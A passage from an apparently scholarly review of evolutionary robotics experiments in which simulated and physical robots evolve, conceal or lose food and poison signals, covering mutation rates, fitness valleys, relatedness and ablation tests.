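The breeding method mattered even with the lights disabled. Clonal colonies selected as whole colonies foraged best, and colonies of unrelated robots selected the same way foraged worst. One likely reason is that selecting a whole colony of unrelated robots also selects its poor foragers, whereas all the members of a clonal colony have the same genome.

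The table shows what happened when robots could use their lights. Each change in performance is relative to populations without lights in the same treatment. These changes come from *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (Mitri, 2009), a thesis that retells the experiment. The last two columns are for populations that signalled poison.

| Colony members | Selection on | Change in performance with lights | Time spent signalling while on poison | Populations that switched to signalling food in the last 200 generations |
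|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colonies | +14.1% | 82.3% | 0 |
| Clones | Individuals | +16.7% | 18.3% | 3 |
| Unrelated | Colonies | +7.1% | 24.0% | 1 |
| Unrelated | Individuals | −4.7% | – | – |

The lights helped wherever robots were clones or colonies competed as units. A robot that loses its place at the food loses it to a copy of itself in a clonal colony, or, under colony selection, to a robot whose score counts towards the same colony total.

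### How much mutation a colony can bear

Each of the genome's 240 bits was flipped with probability 0.01, an average of 2.4 flips per genome, so about 9 per cent of genomes (0.99²⁴⁰) had no flips. One birth in twenty also involved crossover, which joins part of one parent's genome to part of another's.

The effect of a flip on a weight depends on which of its eight bits is flipped. In ordinary binary coding, the change doubles with each bit, from 0.008 for the smallest to about 1 for the largest. Half of all flips therefore change a weight by 0.06 or less. Only flipping the largest bit can change a weight from positive to negative.

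| Event at one birth | Probability |
|---|---|
| No flip anywhere | 0.09 |
| At least one flip among the ten weights that feed the light | 0.55 |
| At least one flip in the weight from the food input to the light | 0.08 |
| That weight changes sign | 0.01 |
| At least one of the 30 weights changes sign | 0.26 |

The thesis describes a slightly larger network, with an eleventh input fixed at −1 and a genome of 264 bits. The longer genome would raise the average to 2.6 flipped bits per genome and leave 7 per cent of genomes unchanged, which makes little difference to the argument.

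These numbers limit how fragile the signalling can have been. If any flip destroyed it, only 9 per cent of the offspring of working colonies would work. Even if selection always preferred working colonies, breeding from the best fifth could multiply their share by at most five, and 5 × 0.09 is 0.45, so their number would more than halve in each generation. Signalling would disappear within a few generations, but in the experiment it lasted for hundreds. For it to last, at least a fifth of the offspring of working colonies must inherit working signalling. With 2.4 flips per birth, no more than about two thirds of flips can destroy it.

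The results set a tighter limit on how often a flip can have silenced the poison signal. In the clonal colonies that signalled poison under colony selection, robots on the poison had their lights on 82.3 per cent of the time. If this average covers whole populations, at most 17.7 per cent of robots can have been entirely silent there, and at most about one flip in twelve can have silenced the signal. The limit does not cover flips that damaged the response to the signal. It also applies only to controllers that had been under selection for hundreds of generations. Such selection favours genomes whose mutated copies still signal, so a newly evolved signal may be more fragile.

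About 91 per cent of robots had a new mutation in both clonal and unrelated colonies. In a clonal colony, all ten robots share each mutation, so one that stops a robot signalling silences the whole colony, which then competes against others whose signals still work. In an unrelated colony, a new mutation affects only one robot. The other nine carry different mutations, and most of them may still signal, so selection on colonies acts against the silent robot only through the small drop in the colony's average.

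### Two codes, and why neither gave way

Floreano and colleagues measured signalling by taking the share of time a robot's light was on at the food and subtracting the share of time it was on at the poison. A score of 1 means that robots always signalled at the food and never at the poison, and −1 means the reverse. To measure how robots responded to the light, they placed one robot 50 cm from a stationary robot with its light on and recorded whether the first robot had moved closer or further away after half a second. They repeated this test four times for each robot in a colony.

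In clonal colonies under colony selection, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to signal at the food and eight at the poison. Robots approached blue light in all 12 food-signalling populations and avoided it in seven of the other eight. The response therefore matched the signal in 19 of the 20 populations, although the fitness score did not require this.

Food signalling brought a higher average score than poison signalling, 259.6 compared with 197.0. Mitri gives the same results as 0.43 and 0.33, on a scale adjusted for the length of the trials. Floreano and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. A robot can keep signalling food for as long as it feeds, whereas a robot that stays on the poison to signal loses a point at every step. A blue light at the food also stays visible when feeding robots hide the food's red glow.

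Despite this difference, none of these populations switched codes in the last 200 generations. Floreano and colleagues argue that this is because a fitness valley separates them from the better code. If a colony that signals poison starts to signal food instead, its members still avoid blue light, so they now stay away from the food. If they start to approach blue light while still signalling poison, they gather at the poison.

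The mutation rates support part of this explanation, because they make a switch in a single step very unlikely. To reverse the signal, the weight from the food input to the light and the weight from the poison input to the light must both change sign. Reversing the response involves up to eight more weights. Even if only two of those had to change sign, the whole switch would need four particular sign changes in one genome, which has a probability of about one in 100 million. A clonal population produced 100 new genomes per generation, or 50,000 in the whole experiment, so any switch almost certainly passed through intermediate colonies.

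It is less certain how badly those intermediate colonies would do. If lights raised the average score in this treatment by 14.1 per cent, the populations without lights must have scored about 206. The populations that signalled poison scored 197.0, which is no better, so nearly all of the average gain from communication came from the 12 populations that signalled food. A colony might therefore be able to stop signalling poison with little loss in score, drift in its response to blue light, and then start to signal food.

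But the populations without lights had spent 500 generations adapting to life without signals. A colony that evolved to rely on a poison signal may do worse than those populations if it suddenly loses the signal. The high rate of signalling, 82.3 per cent, also suggests that selection was maintaining it. Measuring how much these colonies depended on the signal would require an experiment that removed it.

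The absence of switches also shows only that they were rare under these conditions, not that they were impossible. Eight populations evolved for 200 generations each, giving a total of 1,600 generations in which the poorer code could have been replaced. Even if a population switched once in about 530 generations on average, there would be a one in twenty chance of seeing no switch in that time.

### Where populations did switch

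Four populations in other treatments switched from signalling poison to signalling food in the last 200 generations. Three consisted of clones selected as individuals, and one of unrelated robots selected as colonies. In these treatments, robots that signalled poison did so only 18.3 or 24.0 per cent of the time they were on it, depending on the treatment. Their partners therefore received much less information, and colonies would lose less by switching. Floreano and colleagues conclude that this less efficient form of poison signalling permitted the switch.

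Differences in selection are another possible explanation. When clones compete as individuals, all ten robots in a colony carry the same genome, so differences in their scores come from luck, such as starting near the food. Choosing the 200 highest scorers therefore rewards luck as well as good genes. Selecting colonies of unrelated robots is also imprecise, because poor foragers breed if their companions do well. When selection is less precise, a colony with a slightly worse code leaves offspring more often, which makes a poor intermediate stage easier to pass through. The weak signals and the imprecise selection occurred in the same treatments, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

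The switches show that a poor code need not be permanent, even though each mutation alters only a small part of the controller. All four switches were to the better code, as one would expect if selection was still acting during the change, although four is a small sample.

### Unrelated robots that competed as individuals

The lights made foraging worse only when unrelated robots competed as individuals. In all 20 populations, robots tended to have their lights on when far from the food. In 17 of them, robots still approached blue light, which led them away from the food.

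Floreano and colleagues trace this to the early generations, when robots lit up at random. Because robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, and approaching it helped robots find food. At this stage, the light was only a cue. Once others followed the light, a robot at the food did better with its light off, and one further away could draw competitors away from the food by switching its light on. To check this explanation, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they forced robots to light up at random, and these robots also evolved to approach blue light. In the main experiment, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations, as one would expect when following a signal stops being useful.

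The 2007 paper calls this deceptive signalling. Mitri later concluded that the robots were concealing information about the food and did not evolve to deceive each other. Either way, a mutation that turns off the light at the food has opposite effects in the two extreme treatments. In a clonal colony, all ten robots lose a useful signal, so selection removes the mutation. Among unrelated robots that compete as individuals, the mutant keeps its place at the food while its companions search for longer, so the mutation can spread.

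### Two colours and an early divergence

All 20 populations in a treatment began under the same conditions, but some evolved to signal food and others to signal poison. Wischmann, Floreano and Keller (2012), in *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, examined how such differences arise. They evolved 20 populations for 1,000 generations, each made up of 100 groups of 20 clones. The arena contained food but no poison, and robots could detect the food only when they were on it. Each robot could emit green or blue light.

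Stable signalling evolved even though individual mutations could be large. The genomes had 288 bits and the same mutation rate as before, so offspring carried 2.9 flipped bits on average, and only about 6 per cent had none. Weights ranged from −5 to 5, and flipping a weight's most significant bit could change it by about 5.

Every population came to use one of the colours at the food, though the colour varied between populations. In 11 populations, this was the only signal. In the other nine, robots also used the second colour when they were away from the food. The populations with one signal foraged better. Their robots spent an average of 19.6% of their time on the food, compared with 16.8% in the populations with two signals.

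The two kinds of population began to diverge within ten generations. In the populations that ended with one signal, the colour that marked food became common first, and the other colour had nearly disappeared by generation 50. In the rest, the colour that marked the absence of food spread faster and remained. Wischmann and colleagues attribute the difference to the chance order in which mutations and recombinations occurred and spread.

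They tested this by ablation. In each generation of each population, they stopped robots from emitting one of the colours, either on the food or away from it, and measured foraging again. Blocking the food colour at the food reduced performance in both kinds of population. Blocking the second colour away from the food reduced performance only in the populations with two signals, but it did so in every generation after the first, so those robots had come to depend on that signal almost as soon as it appeared.

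The populations with two signals foraged less well than those with one, but they did even worse without their second signal. A population can therefore depend on a signal even when another population does better without it. If the same is true of the poison signallers discussed earlier, their low score does not mean that they could have stopped signalling without doing even worse. Wischmann and colleagues say the fitness valley is probably why no population abandoned the less efficient system.

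### When populations with different codes meet

In each test, Wischmann and colleagues then placed ten robots from one population and ten from another in the same arena. Every group met 20 groups from each of the other 19 populations, which made 760,000 tests in total. At most 14 of the 20 robots could fit on the food at once.

Performance fell in both kinds of population, but by very different amounts.

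| Population | Score with its own kind | Score in mixed groups | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 0.196 | 0.111 | −43.6% |
| Two signals | 0.168 | 0.140 | −16.1% |

The populations that did best on their own did worst in mixed groups. Wischmann and colleagues call this a trade-off between efficiency and robustness, and note that robustness evolved even though no population had ever met outside competitors.

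The difference may come from how the populations use the colours. If one population marks food with blue, and the other marks it with green and emits blue while searching, robots from the first will follow the second's blue lights to places without food. A population with only one signal cannot cause this confusion, because its members rarely light up away from food. The reported averages are consistent with this explanation, but they do not show whether this confusion caused the difference.

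No controller changed in these tests. A signal that worked among clones failed or misled the robots because half the group used a different code. A robot whose code mutates in an unrelated colony faces a similar problem, except that all of its companions may still use the old code.

### A worse system that evolves first

Populations can also end up with a poor signalling system for reasons other than chance. In *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*, Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) found that all 40 populations settled on the less efficient of two systems. A sender looked for food at five sites around a circular track and could signal to a receiver only while both were in a nest. The sender could have indicated the right site by varying the strength of its signal, but receivers came to rely on when the signal began, how long it lasted, or both.

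Timing had an advantage at the start because a sender returned sooner from a nearby site than from a distant one. Its arrival time therefore indicated the site's distance even before it had evolved to communicate. When Bernard and colleagues fixed the sender's speed and direction, this cue disappeared, and populations evolved to use signal strength instead. These populations scored higher (0.510 compared with 0.472), but they took 42 times as many generations to do better than was possible without communication.

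None of the populations that could use timing evolved the better system in 25,000 generations. As with the two colours, the system that became useful first shaped what happened later. The two-colour populations took different paths from the same starting conditions, but the timing cue was available so early that every population that could use it took the same path.

### Changing the genes directly

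In both robot studies, the researchers inferred that changing one link would destroy an established code. Floreano and colleagues inferred it from the close match between signals and responses and from the lack of switches. Wischmann and colleagues have stronger evidence for the signal, because they blocked it and saw foraging decline. Blocking a colour silences every member of a group at once, as a mutation in a clonal team might, but it leaves the network unchanged. Wischmann and colleagues did not reverse the response while keeping the signal, so they did not test the other half of the explanation.

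A direct test would be to flip each of the 240 bits in a genome from an established colony, one at a time. Each altered genome could run in all ten robots, to show its effect in a clonal colony, and in one robot among nine unaltered ones, to show the effect of a lone mutant. Measuring signalling, response and foraging separately would show which flips disrupted signalling or the response to it, and which only made the robots drive badly. Waibel and colleagues made this kind of comparison only in robots that did not signal.

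The nearest case with signals comes from *Emergence of Swarming Behavior*, in which simulated foragers evolved to gather in groups by following one another's signals. The experimenters picked five agents at random from an evolved population and set the weights feeding their signal output to zero, leaving the rest of each controller unchanged. Signalling used energy, so the silent agents saved energy while still benefiting from the signals of others. Their descendants gradually replaced the signallers, and the grouping disappeared.

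## Simulated populations that stop signalling or conceal information

In the Lewis game, a silent mutant loses because sender and receiver succeed or fail together. Many signallers don't benefit when the receiver succeeds. A forager that announces food at a crowded patch may lose its place there, and selection then favours mutants that don't signal. A forager that announces food it has no use for neither gains nor loses, so selection doesn't remove mutations that damage its signal. In both cases, the population can end up with signals that carry little information.

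### How random light gave the food away

Mitri and colleagues studied signallers that do worse when they inform others. They used the arena from the 2007 experiment and the treatment that had produced "deceptive" colonies, in which each group had ten unrelated robots and selection acted on individuals. They evolved 20 populations of robots whose genes controlled their lights for 500 generations, and another 20 whose lights flashed at random and were on half the time, regardless of the robot's location.

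The random lights soon became a cue to the food, because robots gathered there. After the second generation, the area near the food was always brighter than the rest of the arena, and after the ninth, robots were attracted to blue light.

To measure how much a robot could learn from the light, the researchers divided its camera view into four quarters. At each step before the robot reached the food, they ranked the quarters from brightest to dimmest and noted which one contained the food. If *p*₁ is the share of steps on which the food was in the brightest quarter, *p*₂ the share for the second brightest, and so on, the uncertainty about the food's direction is

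*H* = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + *p*₃ log *p*₃ + *p*₄ log *p*₄).

*H* is greatest, at 1.39, when the food is equally likely to be in any quarter. The information index is the proportion of this maximum that the light removes:

*I* = (1.39 − *H*) / 1.39.

It is 0 when the light reveals nothing about the food's direction and 1 when it reveals the direction every time.

When robots controlled their own lights, the index peaked at 0.12 in generation 16. It would have this value if the food were in the brightest quarter on 52 per cent of steps and in each of the other three on 16 per cent. A robot that headed for the brightest quarter would then be right about twice as often as one that chose a quarter at random.

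The light began to carry less information after generation 16, but robots became more attracted to it until generation 36. For about 20 generations, a robot that lit up at the food drew more and more competitors, and robots that stayed dark there left more offspring. After generation 52, robots lit up less at the food than at the poison, and in nearly all of those generations they also lit up less at the food than elsewhere in the arena. Attraction to the light fell between generations 36 and 200.

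### Why the lights never went out completely

Concealment remained incomplete. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2 per cent did so more than half the time. About a third of robots avoided blue light, and another third were more than twice as attracted to it as the average robot.

Mitri and colleagues' explanation is that as the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so hiding the food brought less advantage. Eventually, they argue, selection was so weak that mutation produced new signallers as fast as selection removed them. In support, they found that selection against light at the food was stronger when robots responded more to light. However, the correlation was weak, averaging 0.13, and was significant in only 11 of the 20 populations.

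A simple model shows how this feedback changes the balance between mutation and selection. Suppose mutation adds *u* per generation to *L*, the share of robots that light up at the food. If selection against these robots has a constant strength *s*, it removes *sL* per generation, and their share settles at *u*/*s*. If more light attracts more followers, selection strengthens as *L* grows. With a strength of *kL*, where *k* is a constant, it removes *kL*² per generation, and the share settles at √(*u*/*k*). Reducing mutation to a hundredth of its rate would eventually reduce the share to a hundredth in the first case, but only to a tenth in the second.

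From generation 250 onwards, Mitri and colleagues reduced the rates of mutation and crossover a hundredfold, so that only about one new robot in 38 carried a new mutation. They waited until then because populations with so few mutations from the start did not evolve to forage well. By the end, the frequency of light emission near the food was 0.08, compared with 0.12 at the normal rates.

This drop of a third is much smaller than either version of the model predicts, possibly because selection was too weak to remove the remaining signallers in 250 generations. *The evolution of communication in robots*, Mitri's later summary of her doctoral work, attributes the persistence of the cues to mutation. But robots still lit up at two thirds of the usual rate when mutation had almost stopped, so weak selection must account for much of the remaining light.

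Neither the amount of information nor the attraction to light fell significantly. Mutations had been making some robots emit light at the food, but they had also been making robots worse at finding it. With fewer mutations, robots foraged better, and their concentration near the food rose from 0.83 to 0.91. Each robot there signalled less often, but more of them were there to signal. The information index also depends on the contrast between the food and the rest of the arena, so having fewer robots elsewhere makes the remaining light more informative.

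Some cues are hard to suppress for physical reasons. Mitri and colleagues give the example of a small rodent that owls can hear as it brushes against the forest floor. The rodent can change how and where it moves, but it cannot move silently.

### Relatives give more reliable signals

If robots hide food because informing others can lose them their place at it, they should hide it less from their relatives. *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested this with groups of eight robots and room for six at the food. The researchers mixed clones and unrelated robots to produce relatedness values of 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 and 1, and evolved 30 populations at each value. Selection acted on individuals in every population. They measured reliability with the same index as before, but left out the steps on which a robot saw no blue light.

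Reliability and foraging performance both increased with relatedness (correlations of 0.58 and 0.64, respectively). Groups of seven clones and one unrelated robot, which had a relatedness of 0.75, did not differ significantly in performance from fully clonal groups.

The researchers repeated the experiment with robots that could not see blue light. Mutations could still change when these robots lit up, but the light did not affect performance. Relatedness and performance were no longer correlated, which supports the view that relatedness had improved foraging through the signals.

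Among unrelated robots, signals were less reliable when robots could see the light than when they could not. The blind robots continued to reveal the food by gathering and flashing there, while selection removed much of this information from the populations that could see the light. An accumulation of mutations that damaged signalling does not explain this difference alone, because it should have produced concealment in the blind populations too.

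Total light emission did not change significantly with relatedness, but highly related robots emitted more of their light at the food and less elsewhere. Measuring only the total would have missed this change. It could also have suggested the wrong conclusion, because populations that emitted more light tended to forage worse when the robots were unrelated (a correlation of −0.49) and better when they were clones (0.88).

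### Speakers with nothing to gain

Mutation might erode signalling when speakers gain nothing from informing others. Cangelosi and Parisi examined such speakers in *The Emergence of a "Language" in an Evolving Population of Neural Networks* (1998). Each of 100 simulated organisms foraged on a grid with ten edible and ten poisonous mushrooms. It could always sense the direction of the nearest mushroom, but could tell whether the mushroom was edible only from an adjacent cell. At every step, the program picked another organism at random, showed it the mushroom and passed its three-bit signal to the forager. The speaker received no reward. It also could not stay silent, so communication could fail only if speakers used the same signals for both kinds of mushroom or if different speakers gave the same signal different meanings.

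Useful signals evolved anyway. In one population, most organisms came to use 010 for edible mushrooms and 110 for poisonous ones. Populations with evolved signals ended with an average energy of more than 250 units, compared with just over 150 for populations without signals. Populations whose signals had evolved did about as well as those that received correct labels from the experimenters.

Cangelosi and Parisi trace this to the network's structure, in which five hidden units feed both the movement outputs and the signal outputs. To eat well, an organism has to respond in one way to all edible mushrooms and in another to all poisonous ones, so selection favours networks whose hidden units represent the two kinds differently. The network computes its signals from the same units, so they also tend to differ between the two kinds.

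Signals became informative even in a population where no organism received them. They improved sharply around generation 450, when foraging also improved. Selection could not have favoured these signals for their effect on hearers, so at this stage they were only cues.

The same population provides some evidence of drift. Around generation 950, the signals temporarily became less informative, although foraging did not get worse. Cangelosi and Parisi say that random drift in the weights between the hidden units and the signal outputs probably explains this. These weights did not affect how well an organism foraged, so selection could not correct changes in them. However, a single dip is weak evidence, and the signals did not disappear.

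### A cycle of useful signals and collapse

In a similar simulation, signalling appeared, collapsed and returned. In *How can we explain the emergence of a language*, Mirolli and Parisi placed each organism at one end of an 11-cell corridor with a mushroom at the other end. The organism could recognise the mushroom only from the cell next to it. It gained 30 units for eating an edible mushroom and lost 5 for a poisonous one and 1 for each step. A randomly chosen member of the population stood by the mushroom and sent a signal of two numbers.

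Without useful signals, an organism does best by walking up to every mushroom to inspect it. It wastes nine steps on each of the 210 poisonous mushrooms it meets in its life and reaches 55 per cent of the maximum fitness. With perfect signals, it could stay where it is whenever the mushroom is poisonous.

All ten populations went through the same cycle. Fitness first settled at about 0.55, while signals gradually became more informative because organisms had to tell the mushrooms apart. Once hearers began to rely on the signals, fitness rose quickly. Then the signals suddenly became much worse and misled hearers, so fitness fell. Organisms evolved to ignore signals again, and the cycle restarted. Fitness averaged about 0.65, only slightly above what was possible without communication.

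Mirolli and Parisi attribute the collapse to selection for misleading speakers. A speaker gains no food by misleading a hearer, but the two compete to reproduce. On this account, the speaker therefore benefits when the hearer does badly and loses by being informative.

The advantage of misleading others is small, however. An organism speaks about 420 times in its life. If it misled its hearers every time, so that they skipped every edible mushroom and ate every poisonous one, they would lose 7,350 units of fitness in total. That is about 74 units for each of the 99 other organisms, less than 2 per cent of the maximum fitness of 4,200. The selection method makes such differences matter more by subtracting the lowest fitness in the population from everyone's. But in a population of only 100, chance can also change how common a gene is from one generation to the next.

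The timing fits Mirolli and Parisi's explanation, because misleading signals benefit the signaller only when hearers rely on them. But drift could produce the same timing. Organisms that rely on signals have less need to recognise mushrooms for themselves, so mutations can damage this ability without much loss of fitness. Their own signals would also get worse, because they depend on the same ability. Experimenters could separate the explanations by supplying hearers with correct labels and recording the organisms' own signals without transmitting them. If those signals deteriorated just as quickly, selection for misleading others could not be the cause.

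### How producer biases restart signalling, and what makes it last

In *How producer biases can favor the evolution of communication*, Mirolli and Parisi (2008) use "producer bias" to mean a speaker's tendency to produce informative signals because it has to categorise its surroundings for its own purposes. This bias helps signalling start, because a mutant hearer that responds to these signals benefits at once.

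A producer bias can restart signalling after each collapse, but in the corridor it did not prevent the collapses. *Producer biases and kin selection in the evolution of communication* (2010) similarly uses producer biases to explain how signalling can start, and communication among kin to explain how it can persist when only the receiver benefits directly.

In the corridor, signals improved as Mirolli and Parisi raised the probability that the speaker and hearer were full siblings. A probability of 1 per cent made almost no difference, but 10 per cent worked nearly as well as 100 per cent. They point out that the organisms had already become genetically similar because only a few family lines survived, so even a speaker from another family often shared the hearer's genes.

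Signalling also became more stable when organisms needed their own signals to remember what they had heard. In another version, the speaker signalled once and left, and the hearer had to keep repeating the signal to itself as it walked. A mutation that scrambled an organism's signals could now make it forget the message. Signal quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied between 0.43 and 0.57, compared with 0.25 to 0.45 in the original version.

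*Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (Nunley, 2026) describes a more recent simulation in which some agents depended heavily on hearing their own calls. Nunley evolved pairs of clones that had to reach safe cover before a predator attacked. Only one agent in each pair was warned which cover was safe, and both could hear their own calls as well as their partner's. Of the 112 controllers with perfect scores, 22 called during a threat and needed to hear themselves to keep escaping. When Nunley disabled self-hearing, without mutating the controllers, the fitness of these agents fell from 1.0 to 0.40, while agents that called only after reaching safety still scored 0.90. A mutation that silenced an agent that relied on its own calls would therefore harm that agent, even if its partner did not need the call. Nunley evolved only clones, so the simulation does not show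 whether this dependence could preserve calls between unrelated agents.

Mirolli and Parisi found that learning can also link how well a speaker signals to its own success. In one version of their simulation, organisms were born with random network weights and learned to forage, signal and respond to signals by imitating a parent. Mutation changed only how many lessons they took. Organisms that learned little signalled badly, but they also foraged badly, so selection favoured more learning. Signal quality reached about 0.6 after roughly 200 generations.

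### Whether a controller can deceive or withhold

The science writer Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, described the competing robots' behaviour as deception. Mitri and colleagues wrote of robots that "conceal" and "suppress" information. Which word fits depends partly on whether deception requires intent and partly on what the robots' lights did.

Biologists often define deception by its evolutionary effects. The Scientist's *Do Mine Ears Deceive Me?* applies the word to birdsong that might lead a female to mate against her own interests, without claiming that the male plans this. By this definition, a robot deceives if its ancestors left more offspring because their lights led competitors away from food. The 2007 experiment gives some evidence of such deception, since many unrelated robots lit up away from the food and their companions still approached the light.

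"Concealment" describes these populations better than "deception", although individual robots may have misled others at times. A robot that turns off its light at the food leaves others without information, whereas a deceptive robot gives them a reason to go to the wrong place. If lights had consistently led robots away from food, selection should eventually have made robots avoid light. In the 2009 experiment, robots remained slightly attracted to light until the end, which suggests that it was still somewhat useful.

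"Withholding" raises a similar problem, because it usually suggests that an agent knows something and decides not to share it. A network of 33 weights arguably does neither, so "not signalling" may be more accurate. But "withholding" can be defended on the grounds that the robot's sensor registers the food, its controller could use that input to switch on the light, and its partners would benefit if it did. Used this way, the word describes what information is available to the robot and what the robot does with it, which researchers can measure without settling whether it has intentions. It does not explain why the robot fails to signal, since it applies equally to a robot with a broken signal and to one whose ancestors gained by staying dark.

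### Telling a fault from selected silence

Observing one silent robot may reveal little about why it is silent. A single mutation can change the weight between the food sensor and the light so that the robot goes dark at the food but still lights up elsewhere, and selection for concealment can produce the same weight. A robot that is dark everywhere may be more likely to have a general fault, but this isn't conclusive.

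Researchers can distinguish the causes by changing the signal or the conditions under which populations evolve. The table lists the expected results when agents are unrelated and selection acts on individuals. A "fault" here means a mutation that damages a signal that benefits the signaller.

| Test | Fault | Drift | Selected concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the signal in one silent agent | Its own score rises | Its own score stays about the same | Its own score falls |
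| Evolve receivers that cannot perceive the signal | Signals become less informative | Signals change little | Signals become more informative |
| Evolve many populations from different random genomes | Silent agents are a minority in most populations | Populations differ by chance | Most populations evolve to signal less in the same situations |

The result in the second row comes from the 2011 experiment with blind robots and suggests concealment. The first test would be more direct because it would measure what each silent robot gains or loses. It would need many trials, since a robot's score also depends on its starting position and companions. In a clonal team, researchers would have to restore the signal in every member and compare team scores, because a fault harms the whole team.

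A similar comparison can show whether agents actively avoid helping. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with unrelated partners evolved to help them very little. The experimenters then made the partner invisible, so that a robot could help only by chance. The robots helped visible partners less than invisible ones, which showed that they were avoiding helping. If they had only lacked the ability to help, they should have helped visible partners no less than invisible ones.

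Agents may also stop signalling because receivers no longer need the information, as happened when Montes-Gonzalez gave robots a compass pointing to the food. Restoring the signal would then have little effect on any agent's score. Removing the receivers' other source of information would show whether the signal becomes useful again.

Where selection favours concealment, the robots that signal may be the faulty ones. Some of the 11.2 per cent that lit up at the food more than half the time probably carried recent mutations that selection had not yet removed. The same mutations would have restored signalling in a silent robot in a clonal colony that depended on the light.

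## Experiments that change one link in an evolved pair

Researchers can test how much a pair of agents depends on a signal by switching it off and measuring how much worse the pair does. This is an example of ablation, which means disabling or scrambling one channel or component of a finished controller. Ablation gives direct evidence of what happens when one link of the coordination chain fails, but it does not reproduce a mutation.

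### What ablation leaves out

When Montes-Gonzalez ablated the signal between two robots, the messages stopped but the controllers stayed the same. Such a test shows how much damage losing a whole link can do, but not how often a random mutation would cause that loss. Because the altered pair has no offspring, the test also cannot show whether the loss would spread under selection or whether later generations would do better without the signal. The swarming experiment described earlier is an exception, because the researchers silenced five agents and then let them reproduce.

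A pair that loses its signal may do worse than before but still as well as pairs that evolved without one. Hesp, Heerebout and Phaf (2021), in *Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication*, made both comparisons. They evolved pairs of clones that ate plants, avoided predators and could emit a scent. An agent could smell its partner's scent from further away than it could smell a plant or a predator. In the final population of 36 pairs, the researchers set all the connection weights used for communication to zero. Mean fitness fell from 3,525 to 2,300, close to the 2,344 of pairs that had evolved without the scent.

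Only the fittest pairs lost much fitness without the scent. Four of the 36 pairs had a mean fitness of 12,335, while the other 32 averaged about 2,420, only slightly more than pairs without the scent. For most pairs, a mutation that removed the scent would probably have reduced fitness little. Some of the top scores may also have been partly luck, since each was an average of only twelve tests. All 36 pairs came from one population.

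Setting weights to zero is more like a mutation than blocking messages is, because it changes the controller itself. But mutations in this simulation shifted weights by only about 0.01 on average, so no single mutation would have removed the whole channel.

### Three robot teams with the same score

Montes-Gonzalez evolved three clonal teams under the main condition, in which robots had no compass. Each run had a population of 48 controllers and lasted 150 generations. Montes-Gonzalez then tested the best controller from each run in 100 new one-minute episodes with three versions of the one-bit signal. In the normal version, the signal worked as it had during evolution. In the second, no signals arrived. In the third, signals arrived whenever the partner sent them, but from a random direction, so a robot could tell that its partner had signalled but not where the partner was.

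Fitness is the share of the episode that the robots spend on the food, averaged over the two.

| Team | Normal signal | No signal | Random direction | Time signalling on food | Time signalling off food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | 0.588 | 0.460 | 0.353 | 96.3% | 1.3% |
| Silent | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.566 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Beacon | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.203 | 82.5% | 99.8% |

The first team evolved a referential signal, which a robot sends mainly in a particular situation, in this case when it is on food. The second team never signalled, and each robot searched alone. Robots in the third team signalled almost all the time.

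With the normal signal, the three fitness scores did not differ significantly, but the teams were not equally robust to losing it. Without signals, each robot in the referential team spent 7.7 seconds less on the food, and the proportion of episodes with both robots on the food fell from 86 to 53 per cent. A mutation that silenced this team would reduce its fitness by about a fifth. The silent team did not face this risk because it had no signal.

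Random directions harmed the referential team more than silence did. A robot that receives no signal keeps searching, but one that follows a false direction drives away from the food its partner has found. The two-site calculation gave the same difference between a muted signal and a misleading one, and this experiment measured it in an evolved controller.

Two of the three teams used a signal, but three runs are too few to show how often signalling evolves. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 10 to 99 per cent. The tests cover only the best controller from each run, so they do not show how the rest of each population would have responded.

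### Why the beacon result is hard to read

The beacon team's score fell from 0.600 to 0.103 when its signals stopped arriving, by far the largest drop. Montes-Gonzalez warns against treating this drop as a measure of the value of the signal's information. If a signal is almost always on, the partner's network may come to rely on it as a constant input.

Suppose a robot receives a constant signal that adds 0.8 to the sum driving one wheel, while all its other inputs together add −0.5. The sum is 0.3, so the wheel turns forwards. Removing the signal leaves −0.5, so the wheel turns backwards. The robot then drives badly, even though the constant signal could not have given it any information.

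The pauses in the signal cause another problem. Robots in the beacon team were silent for 17.5 per cent of their time on the food but only 0.2 per cent of their time elsewhere. Silence was therefore nearly 90 times as likely when the sender was on the food. If receivers had evolved to use these pauses, blocking every signal would mislead them, because it would imitate a partner that was always on the food. Montes-Gonzalez did not test whether receivers used the pauses.

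In the test with random directions, the signals still arrived and the nearly constant input stayed in place, but the score fell to 0.203. The receivers must therefore have been using the direction. But false directions can themselves do harm, so this drop does not measure the value of the lost information either.

### What the larger arena showed

Montes-Gonzalez also tested the three teams in an arena 1.5 metres square, which has more than twice the floor area, with the same food patch and episodes of 90 seconds. Searching alone takes longer there, so a signal sent from the food is more useful. The referential team lost only 5 per cent of its fitness, compared with 23 per cent for the beacon team and 36 per cent for the silent one.

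Three new teams then evolved in the larger arena from the start. Again, one evolved a referential signal, one a beacon and one no signal, but this time their scores differed widely (0.551, 0.229 and 0.387 respectively). In this small sample, the harder task did not make signalling more common, but it increased the advantage of a referential signal.

These scores can show separately how much better a signalling team does than the silent team from the same arena, and how much a signalling team loses when its own signals stop arriving.

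| Team | Advantage over the silent team | Loss without signals |
|---|---|---|
| Referential, small arena | 0.014 | 0.128 |
| Beacon, small arena | 0.026 | 0.497 |
| Referential, large arena | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Beacon, large arena | −0.158 | 0.147 |

In the small arena, the referential signal brought almost no advantage over searching alone, but the team that used it still depended on it. In the large arena, the beacon team did worse than the silent team and would have done even worse without its signal. A mutation that breaks a signal can therefore be harmful even if teams with the signal never did better than silent ones, as in Wischmann and colleagues' two-colour populations.

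The beacon's poor result in the large arena may be particular to that run. The beacon team that evolved in the small arena lost 23 per cent of its score when it moved to the large one. That would put its score there at about 0.46, twice that of the beacon team that evolved in the large arena.

### When the receiver does not need the signal or cannot use it

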